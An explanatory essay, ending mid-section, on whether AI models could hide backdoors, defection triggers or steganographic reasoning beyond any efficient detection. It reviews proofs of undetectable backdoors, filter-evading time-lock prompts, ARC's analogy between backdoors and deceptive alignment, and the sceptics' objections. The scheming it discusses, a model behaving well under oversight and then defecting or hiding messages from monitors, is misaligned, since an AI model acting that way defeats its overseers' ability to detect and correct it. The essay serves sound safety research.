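# Whether trained AI systems could actually implement cryptographic concealment

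## What it means for a model to hide something cryptographically

Something is cryptographically concealed if no efficient checker can detect it unless a standard assumption of cryptography is false. Cryptographers developed the idea for secret messages between people. In the 2020s, some of them applied it to neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers (weights) behind modern AI, and proved that a person who builds a network can put things into it that no feasible inspection would find. Their proofs assume a builder who holds a secret key. AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI system could end up with something equally well hidden that nobody put there, or could hide something this well by its own efforts, and the question remains open.

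Something can be hard to read without being hidden in this strict sense. Mary, Queen of Scots, wrote to her fellow conspirator Anthony Babington in a cipher that replaced letters with invented symbols. *Lecture 1* of Barak's university course on cryptography recounts how Elizabeth I's spies read the letters anyway, by matching the most common symbols to the most common letters. E makes up about one letter in eight of ordinary English and Z fewer than one in a thousand, so a page or so of text is usually enough for this method. Counting the letters takes an afternoon, even though a simple letter-for-letter substitution has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, by the count in Nita-Rotaru's lecture slides (2012), and a machine testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need some 13 years to try them all.

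By contrast, a modern cipher such as AES-128 uses a 128-bit key, made of 128 random zeros and ones. The US standards agency NIST puts the number of possible keys at about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The same machine would need about 10¹³ years to search them, several hundred times the age of the universe. Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) gives a lower figure of 9 billion years, which implies a searcher roughly a thousand times faster. More importantly, according to the article, trying every key is still the only known way to break AES-128 after some thirty years.

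A cipher with a large number of keys is still unsafe if there is a shortcut to breaking it. Germany's wartime Enigma machine had, in theory, about 10¹¹³ settings, but the Allies broke it. Barak writes that in 1941 Mavis Batey, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park, noticed that a long intercepted message contained no letter L. Enigma never encrypted a letter as itself, so she inferred that the operator had pressed L over and over, and that helped her decode the next message.

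Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security then depends entirely on the key, which has to be random because an enemy who knows the method can rerun any predictable way of choosing keys. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, generated its supposedly unpredictable numbers from the time of day and a process number. It kept the procedure secret, but two doctoral students reverse-engineered it and showed how to attack it.

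### The vocabulary of the proofs

*Lecture 2* of Kalai's MIT cryptography course (2025) builds its definitions on a *security parameter*, λ, which for most purposes is the length of the key in bits. Raising λ makes the work slightly harder for honest users and vastly harder for an attacker. A procedure counts as "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, such as λ² or λ¹⁰. Trying every key is not efficient, because the time doubles with each added bit. The definitions hold honest users to one particular power but allow the attacker any power, however high. The proofs therefore still apply to an overseer with far more computing power than the model under inspection. Kalai admits that this idea of feasibility is far from what is feasible in reality. Practitioners prefer concrete numbers, for instance a λ of 256 and an attacker limited to 2¹²⁸ operations.

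An attacker can always guess a key and get lucky, so no definition can require every attack to fail. Cryptographers instead require the attacker's *advantage*, the improvement over blind guessing, to be *negligible*. This means that for every polynomial p, the advantage is smaller than 1/p(λ) once λ is large enough. A chance of 1 in 2^λ is negligible, but a chance of 1 in λ² is not. When λ is 128, 1 in λ² is 1 in 16,384, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, while 1 in 2^λ is the chance of tossing 128 heads in a row.

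*Computational indistinguishability* can be described as a game. Someone tosses a coin in private and, depending on the result, gives a checker either an encrypted "yes" or an encrypted "no". In the case of AI, the checker gets either an honest network or a doctored one. The checker then guesses which it received. The two are indistinguishable if every efficient checker is right with probability at most ½ + µ(λ), where µ is negligible in the security parameter λ. They may differ a great deal, but no efficient test can tell them apart noticeably better than random guessing.

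A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. A laptop can do it at once, but nobody has published an efficient method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Formally, a function f is infeasible to invert if every efficient attacker, given f(x) for a random input x, has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output.

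A *pseudorandom function* is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* requires that no efficient algorithm can tell the function from a truly random one, even an algorithm that chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. The keyholder can compute any output on demand, so nobody has to store a table of random values.

Only the holder of the key can produce a *digital signature*, but anyone can verify it (slides from MIT's *Foundations of Cryptography*). It works like a wax seal, which only the owner of the ring can press but every recipient can inspect.

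*Obfuscation* is rewriting a program so that it behaves identically but nobody can make sense of it. *CS 594* (Block, 2026) defines identical behavior as giving the same output as the original program for every input. Cryptographers first hoped that the new program would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, but *Lecture 19* (Wu, 2018) notes that this is impossible in general. They settled on a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If you obfuscate one of two programs that are equal in size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one you started with. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a candidate construction appeared in 2013, researchers spent the following years breaking many of the constructions or their underlying assumptions, and a construction based on well-studied assumptions followed in 2021.

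### Three things a model might hide

A model could hide a behaviour in its weights behind a *backdoor*, a change to the model that alters its behaviour only on inputs containing a secret trigger. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a network that approves or denies loan applications. A dishonest contractor who trained it could sell customers a slight adjustment to their data that always produces approval. Four cryptographers have proved that some backdoors of this kind escape every efficient test. Safety researchers also worry about a *defection trigger*, an input that makes a model that behaved well in training stop doing so, without any contractor having planted it. If the trigger were a particular date, it would be an ordinary secret that a tester could find by trying enough dates, but if it were something like a valid digital signature,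 random testing would practically never produce one.

A model could also hide a message or a line of reasoning inside the text it writes. Language models often work through a problem in words before they answer, and overseers can read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. *Steganography*, hiding a message so that an observer does not notice there is one, would defeat this monitoring. It has to meet a harder test than encryption, because encrypted text looks like noise and shows a monitor that something is hidden, whereas steganographic text must pass for ordinary writing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers such encoding possible in theory. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the institute's research agenda, asks whether there are bounds on how much anyone could hide in natural language this way, and whether paraphrasing a model's text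 would be a reliable remedy.

The remaining possibility is a flaw in an argument put to a judge with limited time. Many approaches to training safe AI, according to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, rely on humans or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones, and such a supervisor may have to assess reasoning that it could not have produced. If one step in a thousand-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of catching it. A judge with more time could check every step, but extra time would not help much if the false step were a claim that the smaller prime factor of some 600-digit number ends in a 7, since the only known way to check the claim is to factor the number. The flaw need not be deliberate. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither the judge nor an equally able opponent can locate, and its author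 may not be able to locate it either. A backdoor or a coded message, by contrast, is useless unless someone or something can supply the trigger or read the code.

### Two ways it could come about

Training might produce cryptographic concealment without anyone intending it. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, each of which slightly improves the model's score on the examples at hand. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* warns that a model may do well on its training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and still act unsafely in a different setting. But to produce cryptographic concealment, the adjustments would have to arrive at something that works like a keyed scheme, which is a much more specific outcome than unsafe behaviour in a new setting.

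A capable model might also hide something on purpose, as part of *scheming*, in which a model behaves well under oversight in order to pursue a different goal later. A scheming model would take the place of the human builder in the proofs. It could draw on published cryptography to choose a method and apply it.

An objection to one of these possibilities often doesn't apply to the other. Perhaps nothing in the training process favors discovering a signature scheme, but that matters little if the model has read a textbook on signatures. A model in ordinary use cannot edit its own weights, so it would be hard for the model to plant a backdoor in itself, but this doesn't prevent training from planting one, because training edits the weights.

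### What the overseer can see, and what a proof adds

How well something is hidden depends on what the checker may look at. A customer who can only send inputs and read outputs has *black-box access*. Someone with *white-box access* can also read the network's weights and internal activity. A developer that trained the model itself may also have the training record, which consists of the data, the random numbers that set the starting weights, and copies of the network saved along the way. This matters for reading the theorems, because the white-box defender in the work that Quanta Magazine covers can scrutinise every detail of the trained network, but a developer with a full record knows things that this defender does not. An overseer may also be able to act without detecting anything. One of the four cryptographers, Or Zamir, compared scrubbing a possibly backdoored network to using hand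 sanitiser, which people do without first finding out whether their hands are dirty.

If every existing tool failed to find a hidden behaviour in some model, that would be worrying, but it would show little about whether the tools of five years from now would fail too. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount taken from a repeating keyword, which flattens the letter counts used to break Mary's cipher. People thought it unbreakable for some three hundred years. Charles Babbage broke it in 1854 but did not publish his method, and Friedrich Kasiski published a break in 1863.

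A cryptographic proof supports a much stronger claim. It shows how to turn any efficient checker that finds the hidden thing into an efficient solution to a problem that researchers have long tried and failed to solve. If that problem really is hard, then no efficient checker, including any invented in the future, can find the hidden thing. This also applies to better tools for reading the insides of networks, as long as they run efficiently and use only the information that the proof allows the checker.

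Kalai points out that secure encryption of this kind could not exist if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and even a proof that they do is not known to be enough to show that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers therefore assume that one-way functions exist, and few of them worry about this assumption.

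The greater danger for an outsider is reading more into a theorem than it proves. Barak gives the example of a definition that counts an encryption scheme as secure if nobody can recover the key from the encrypted message with a better chance than guessing. A scheme that picks a random key, ignores it, and sends the message in plain text lets everybody read the message, but it is provably secure under that definition because the message contains no information about the key.

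The detail most easily lost in theorems about AI is which networks they cover. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient method fails on some instances, even if the instances people actually meet are easy. Encryption needs more than this, because keys are chosen at random and nearly every key has to be secure. For the same reason, a one-way function is defined as hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs. But this randomness enters only after someone has designed the scheme. A theorem that an undetectably backdoored network exists is still a *worst-case construction* with respect to networks, meaning it shows that such a network is possible but doesn't show that one arises in practice.

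### Where the views part

Some researchers treat proofs that a model can hide something as a limit on any plan for overseeing AI. Others reply that the proofs rely on constructions that ordinary training would not produce. A third group largely accepts that reply but argues that a scheming model could build such constructions deliberately.

The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether training would ever find a scheme of this kind and whether it would reward a model for having one, both of which UK AISI lists as unclear for steganography. The second is whether a model could carry out the computation, since the known methods for cryptographically strong steganography usually need circuits much deeper than a language model's internal processing. The third is where the secret key would come from and whether separate copies of the model would end up with the same one. The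 fourth is whether a model needs hiding this strong, since a scheme that a determined analyst could break in principle might already get past the overseers the model is likely to meet.

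## The view that provable hiding is a limit to plan for

Some researchers conclude from the proofs that the safety of an AI system should not depend on finding every bad behaviour inside it. They argue that no general method of inspection can rule out cryptographic hiding, so a plan for oversight has to work even if the inspectors miss something. They can hold this view without believing that any existing model hides something cryptographically.

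### A trigger that no tester can produce

A simple example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shows how a tester can know everything about a model and still fail. It concerns a training method that he had proposed and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explores. Developers train a second AI system, the adversary, to look for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. They penalise the model for its behaviour on those inputs, and repeat the process. If the adversary found every bad input, the finished model would behave acceptably on all of them.

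Suppose the model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has made public. Even if the adversary understands the model perfectly and knows this rule, it would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour, and nobody knows how to do that in a feasible time. The bad behaviour therefore never appears in training, so the developers can't penalise it. If someone factors the number years later and publishes the answer, the model may come across it and misbehave.

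The model needs very little computing power for this, because it only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, which is the easy direction of a one-way function. The adversary has to factor RSA-2048, which is the hard direction, so it could have a million times the model's computing power and still fail. The model doesn't contain the primes either, so an overseer could not extract them from it.

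Christiano meant the example to be silly, and nobody expects a real model's behaviour to depend on RSA-2048. It is an extreme case of the more ordinary problem that a deployed model will meet situations testers could not reproduce beforehand. For instance, a model might change its behaviour once it received results from computers far more powerful than any that existed during its training. Its developers could not fake those results without such computers.

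In this example only the trigger is hidden. Anyone who can read the model can see the rule, so developers could let the adversary describe a bad input instead of producing one, as Christiano himself suggested. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" would then be an acceptable answer. Readers who discussed the example online suggested editing the model's internals. If one part of the network checks for the factors and another part misbehaves when the check succeeds, a small edit can make the check always succeed. Developers could then train the model until no such edit made it misbehave.

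The editing test can raise false alarms. A well-behaved model that can predict what a hostile opponent would do must contain something that represents hostile behaviour, and a small edit might connect that part to the model's own actions. The developers would then be penalising a useful ability.

The more serious reply is that the model could contain the rule in a form nobody would recognise. In general, it takes a lot of computation to tell whether two circuits compute the same function. If the check for the factors were scrambled and spread across the network, the developers might not know what to edit, and it might take very large changes to make the model act as though it had seen the factors. Whether a network can hide a rule this well is a mathematical question, which cryptographers have answered for some kinds of network.

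### What cryptographers have proved about models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines an undetectable backdoor by comparing two trainers of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. An honest trainer returns an ordinary network, while a dishonest trainer returns a network and keeps a key that lets anyone who has it flip the network's answer by changing any input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if the two trainers' networks are computationally indistinguishable.

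The black-box result covers every classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A checker who can query both the clean network and the backdoored one still has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. Accuracy tests don't help, because the two networks score practically the same. Even a checker who has collected inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one.

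The white-box result is more striking but covers far fewer networks: two simple designs that have one hidden layer and rely heavily on random numbers. The checker sees every weight, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. The dishonest trainer runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with those random numbers. Detecting the tampering in one design would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In the other, it would require finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a large random network. Cryptographers believe both problems are infeasible to solve. A developer that generates its own random numbers is safe from this attack, so the result matters mainly to people who buy models from someone else.

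These theorems also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produces networks that no slight change to the input can fool. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that method, no efficient test can distinguish these robust networks from a backdoored one that a slight change can fool on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies to any future robust training method.

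Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box backdoors to networks with many layers. They also report a weakness in the earlier work that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. In the lattice-based design, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the keyholder's do, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gave its owner no real advantage.

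Their own backdoor gives the owner a different power, which is to find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Someone could use such pairs to cause false alarms or missed detections in a sensitive system. The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink differences by more than a bounded factor.
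- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as the pixel values of a digital image are.

Under these conditions, the backdoored and honest networks are so close statistically that even a checker with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the checker's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slowly growing factors. For a ten-thousandfold compression, that is about 0.01. This result is stronger than the 2022 one because it holds however much computing power the checker has, but weaker because the advantage shrinks too slowly to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense.

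A checker with unlimited computing power could still find the colliding pairs by brute force, but it couldn't tell whether anybody had planted them, because honest networks contain such pairs too. The paper may be most useful to people who worry about AI systems that nobody has tampered with, because if standard assumptions about lattices hold, every network that meets the three conditions contains pairs of inputs that it wrongly treats as alike and that no efficient search will find. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that some natural networks have cryptographic hardness built into them. However, a hidden failure to tell some inputs apart is very different from a hidden plan to misbehave. Large language models also do not normally begin with a fixed random layer that compresses their input. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an earlier construction did plant white-box backdoors in language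 models, but that it required even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

A different group of theorems concerns the filters that companies place around a model to block harmful requests and answers. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) considered a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards and has no access to the model's weights. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no such filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that one-way functions and *time-lock puzzles* exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, whatever method is used. The sender and the model need no shared secret, because the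 model can do enough computation to solve the puzzle and the filter can't.

Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that read the model's answers. This one holds even if the filter can use more computing power than the model, but it requires the harm itself to be hard to recognise. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. In the theorem, working out whether an answer is harmful can take far longer than either the model or the filter can run.

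Both results show that some such model exists, and Ball and colleagues describe its behaviour as stylised. They argue that existence is enough for their purpose, because a regulator who requires an outside filter needs it to work with any model. They conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights. The white-box theorems make that advice look less reassuring, since an auditor with all the weights can still miss a backdoor in the networks those theorems cover.

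Goldwasser and colleagues draw the conclusion that gives this view its name. Anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume that it may contain a backdoor, and should look for protection that does not depend on detecting one. They considered several kinds:

- The client can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.
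- The client can train the network a little further and hope to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors based on signatures can survive this. They left the question open for their white-box backdoors.
- The client can add random noise to each input before the network sees it. This works if the client knows roughly how large the backdoor's changes to an input are. A dishonest trainer who knows what noise to expect can design around it.

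### Training in the role of the attacker

People inserted all of these backdoors deliberately. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded, asked what the mathematics would imply for a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* concerns a model that reasons about its training objective and performs well until it sees signs that training is over. This is usually called *deceptive alignment*, a form of scheming.

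Such a deceptive model resembles a backdoored network. A cooperative model corresponds to the original network, and the defection trigger corresponds to the backdoor's trigger. In both cases, the two models behave almost identically on ordinary inputs but differently on a few rare ones. With the deceptive model, however, ordinary training takes the attacker's place.

ARC treats training as an attacker only as a worst-case assumption, not because training intends to deceive. A defence that beats every possible attacker also beats whatever training produces, so nobody has to predict what that will be. ARC admits that this leaves a dilemma, because an unrestricted attacker always wins, but any particular restriction may not describe training realistically.

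Under this analogy, the 2022 theorems imply that nobody could reliably tell whether a finished model is deceptive by inspecting it. But an overseer could instead check, as each input arrives, whether it is making the model defect. ARC calls this dynamic detection, and calls examining the model alone static detection. Dynamic detection is easier because the overseer doesn't have to find the trigger. In the RSA-2048 example, the overseer would see the two primes at the same moment as the model.

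*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach but does not try to detect anything. The defender uses only black-box access to the suspect model and replaces its answer with a corrected one that is usually right. The paper gives efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, which are far simpler than a language model.

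### The detection game

To find out when dynamic detection is possible, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned it into a game. The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and they all belong to some fixed class F, such as all circuits up to a certain size. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D, which says how likely each input is.
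2. A random draw from D selects the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker looks at x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\*, also from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw as many further inputs from D as it has time for. It must then say which of the two pairs it received.

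The class F is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method of defence wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger in step 2 has to be random. If attackers could pick it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Either function could then be the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. In a class where each function returns 1 on one special input and 0 everywhere else, an attacker who saw the trigger first could make it f's special input and give f\* a different one at random. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always have to judge the function on an input where it returns 0, so the backdoored pair would look exactly like the honest one. In effect, the attacker would have removed an existing backdoor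 instead of inserting a new one.

### A defender with unlimited computing

Theorem 4.1 of the paper shows that whether a defender with unlimited computing can win depends on the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class consists of the functions on a number line that return 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it. These functions can give a single point either label, but with two points, no cut-off can label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so the VC dimension is 1. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

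The theorem says that the defender's best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender therefore wins almost every time if and only if ε, the rate at which the two functions disagree, is small compared with 1/VC(F).

To win, the defender trains a new function on a random sample of inputs labeled with the suspect function's answers. The sample will probably contain no input on which the original and backdoored functions differ, in which case the new function learns to imitate the original. The defender repeats this several times with fresh samples and takes the new functions' majority answer on the input being tested. If that answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender declares the input the trigger.

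The sample size, m, is a compromise. A new function trained on about m examples predicts wrongly with probability at most VC(F)/m, so m must be much larger than the VC dimension. But the chance that the sample includes a point of disagreement is up to about m · ε, so m must also be much smaller than 1/ε. Both are possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). If ε is about as large as 1/VC(F), an attacker can choose a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change the answer on one of them. The answers on the others then give no clue about the original answer.

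Some invented numbers show why this looked like good news. Suppose a model with roughly a trillion parameters has a VC dimension of 10¹², and its deceptive version disagrees with the cooperative one on one input in 10¹⁵. If training uses 10¹³ examples, the expected number of disagreements is 10¹³ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.01. There is about a 99% chance that none of the training examples would distinguish the two versions, in which case nothing in the data would push the model towards cooperation.

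The same rarity helps the defender, because 10⁻¹⁵ is a thousand times smaller than 1/VC. With samples of 3 × 10¹³ examples, each newly trained function has about a 3% chance of predicting wrongly and a 3% chance of having been trained on an input where the two versions disagree. A vote among several of these functions would be quite reliable. If the two versions disagreed on one input in 10¹¹, training would include 100 disagreements on average and could correct the deceptive behaviour. ARC reasons that frequent disagreement gets trained away and rare disagreement lets the defender win, provided that developers use more training data as models grow.

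The defence requires a lot of computation even in theory. In the example, each vote requires a training run three times the size of the original, and the exact method in the proof takes exponential time. ARC still considers such defences worth studying, because an approximation that needs less computation sometimes works well in practice.

ARC has a more basic reason to doubt that this defence would catch a deceptive model. The vote works against a random trigger because a newly trained function is unlikely to share it. But a deceptive model's trigger comes from its reasoning about whether it is still in training. If ordinary training led one model to reason that way, it could easily lead the new ones to do the same. They would then defect on the same inputs, and the vote would approve the defection.

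Christiano and colleagues found another method that works nearly as well in the game. It compares the suspect function with a similar one chosen at random, with closer functions more likely to be chosen. Both methods are forms of *regularisation*, which means replacing a strange function with a more normal one that behaves much the same. ARC doubts that this would help against deception, because deceptive models may not be strange. Regularisation might favour a general habit of planning towards goals, and a model with that habit could be the deceptive one. Success in the game is therefore only weak evidence that the defence would work against a real deceptive model.

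### A defender with limited computing

Real overseers also have limited computing power. Theorem 5.2 covers an efficient defender and the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations and, according to ARC, essentially as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the attacker can insert a backdoor that no efficient defender detects with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

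In the theorem, the defender has the complete circuit and an input, which is the trigger if the circuit has a backdoor. The defender only has to say whether the input is the trigger, but still can't do noticeably better than guessing at random. The original and backdoored circuits differ on exactly one input out of 2ⁿ, or about one in 10⁷⁷ for 256-bit inputs.

With unlimited computing, the same defender would win almost every time, because a circuit whose description is a billion bits long belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at most a billion, and a disagreement rate of 10⁻⁷⁷ is tiny compared with one in a billion. The circuit contains all the information needed to spot the trigger, and the attacker relies on the amount of computing it would take to extract it.

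Simpler kinds of function do not give the attacker this protection. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defence. They also found a defence that takes very little computation for decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, each question on a path halves the share of inputs that continue along it. A rule that affects almost no inputs must therefore sit at the end of a long path. The defender runs the tree once, counts the questions and raises the alarm if there were unusually many.

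This defence examines how the function reached its answer and doesn't have to train anything new. Christiano and colleagues call such defences *mechanistic* and think they have a better chance of working on deceptive models. If a detector could recognise the mechanism by which a model works out that it is no longer in training, it would not matter that retraining produces the same deception. However, they have few examples so far. A simple extension would look for a trigger in a logical formula by checking whether any component receives an unusual combination of inputs. This check would miss the backdoor in a formula found by Thomas Read, whom the paper credits, because every combination at every component occurs at least one time in eight on random inputs. The backdoor becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

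The attacker's method in Theorem 5.2 also relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. Training has no attacker to hand over a key, but developers can record the whole process that produced their model, and ARC suggests that this record might serve as the key. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) recommended that researchers examine the training data and the model as it trains to see when something like a backdoor appears. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its defender sees only the finished circuit, but the paper doesn't prove that a training record would be enough. Christiano and colleagues leave that to future versions of the game, in which the defender would learn more about how the function was produced.

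### From exact obfuscation to the informal kind

The backdoor in Theorem 5.2 uses a pseudorandom function with a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at one chosen point and reveals nothing about the value there. Obfuscation then hides the change. ARC concedes that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, but considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense. Such a network would match a cooperative model in all but a few places and be too tangled for anyone to find them.

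ARC's evidence for the looser claim is that most trained networks remain largely obscure to people who try to reverse-engineer them, although nobody set out to obscure them. This is good evidence that training can produce networks that are hard to read, but much weaker evidence that they will stay that way, because the theorem's guarantee against all future efficient checkers depends on the exact construction, which ARC does not expect training to find. Better tools might decipher a network that is merely tangled, as Babbage eventually broke the Vigenère cipher. ARC concludes that researchers should treat obfuscation as a potential problem for detecting deceptive models in practice, but does not claim that detection is impossible.

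## The view that the proofs describe constructions training would not produce

Sceptics accept the theorems but doubt that they apply to networks nobody has tampered with. Nearly every proof assumes that someone constructs the concealment, and no one does this in ordinary training. ARC partly concedes the point, describing its own results as limited by the strength of the analogy between backdoors and deception. The objection rests on several arguments, some much stronger than others.

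### Some model, or this model?

Ball and colleagues proved that a filter much faster than the model it guards can fail to recognise harmful prompts. Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, later taught it at MIT. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) includes a remark on how to read the theorem, which is easily taken as a claim about the models people use today.

Write G for a source of innocent prompts and M for an honest language model. G′ is a source of harmful prompts and M′ is a malicious model. Let E(G, G′, M′) mean that prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output, while no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish them from prompts from G. Leaving out the technical conditions, the two claims are:

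| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | ∀G, M ∃G′, M′ : E(G, G′, M′) | For every innocent source and every honest model, someone could build a malicious model and a source of harmful prompts that get past the filter together. |
| Not proved | ∀G, M ∃G′ : E(G, G′, M) | For every innocent source and every honest model, some source of harmful prompts already gets past the filter and works on that same model. |

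In the theorem, M′ is a wrapper that someone builds around M. It checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle. If it finds one, it solves the puzzle and answers the harmful request inside. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to M. An honest M has no part that looks for puzzles, so the theorem gives no reason to expect these prompts to affect it. Someone could add an undetectable wrapper to any model, but it doesn't follow that a given model has one.

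The 2022 theorems about undetectable backdoors also don't show how likely training is to produce one. Suppose a developer puts the chance that training gave a model such a backdoor at one in a million. If an inspection then finds nothing, the chance is still about one in a million. The theorems imply that the inspection is nearly worthless against this kind of backdoor, but they give the developer no reason to raise the original estimate, which has to come from evidence about training.

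Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator needs a filter that works with any model. This is a good point about regulation, but it doesn't help predict what training will produce.

Bogdanov and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, every network that meets their three conditions has colliding inputs that no efficient search will find, even if the trainer was honest. So it would be wrong to claim that cryptographic hardness appears only in networks that have been tampered with. But nobody has proved that every network in some natural class hides a *behaviour*, such as defecting on a secret signal, and hidden behaviour is what most people in this debate worry about.

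### Special structure

The lattice-based backdoor from 2022 works in a network whose units compute cosines. Cosines suit the construction because they repeat at regular intervals, as a lattice does. Most modern networks use units that don't repeat, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. UK AISI lists finding a more general method that imposes less structure on the network as an open problem.

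White-box backdoors don't require periodic units, since Goldwasser and colleagues built their other one from ReLUs. But that network has one hidden layer of random numbers, and its owner tunes only a single threshold. Its guarantee is also weaker. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the checker's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero in this case but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

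Eggen and colleagues also report similarly undetectable backdoors in two standard types of image network, a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test would reveal the backdoor. They tried a range of existing defences, and none removed it without making the network unusable. An attacker still has to alter the weights after training. The conjecture also assumes that the checker can't train a clean network for comparison, but a developer checking its own model usually could.

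Eggen and colleagues also make a claim more relevant to the sceptics, that every trained network already contains directions in its internal activity that an attacker could exploit. Their measurements give this some support. They tested the same doctored images on the networks before and after altering the weights. In one test, the unaltered Vision Transformer mistook doctored images of cars for trucks 91% of the time, and altering the weights raised this only to 95%. In another test, with two types of blood cell, altering the weights raised the error rate from 0% to 89%. So training alone sometimes produced most of the weakness. However, researchers have known for years that small changes to an image can fool a network, and the measurements don't show that this weakness is cryptographically hidden.

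*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) does claim a proof for image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way. It shows that detecting its backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the statistical problem of telling whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is pure guesswork.

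The proof relies on an unusual comparison between the backdoored network and a copy of the original with random noise added, rather than the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because, under a mild condition, the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy's weights are no longer the kind that training naturally produces.

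The comparison seems reasonable for a customer who downloads a model from a stranger and may have no idea what the original weights looked like. But a developer asking what its own training run has produced needs to know whether a checker could distinguish the backdoored network from an untouched one, and the proof leaves that open. The developer would probably also notice the drop in accuracy, which was between 1.5 and 8 percentage points on one standard set of images.

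The argument from special structure is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, when the only white-box proofs covered networks with one hidden layer. It will probably weaken further. But the more recent constructions still need an attacker, so they don't refute the argument about quantifiers.

### Precision

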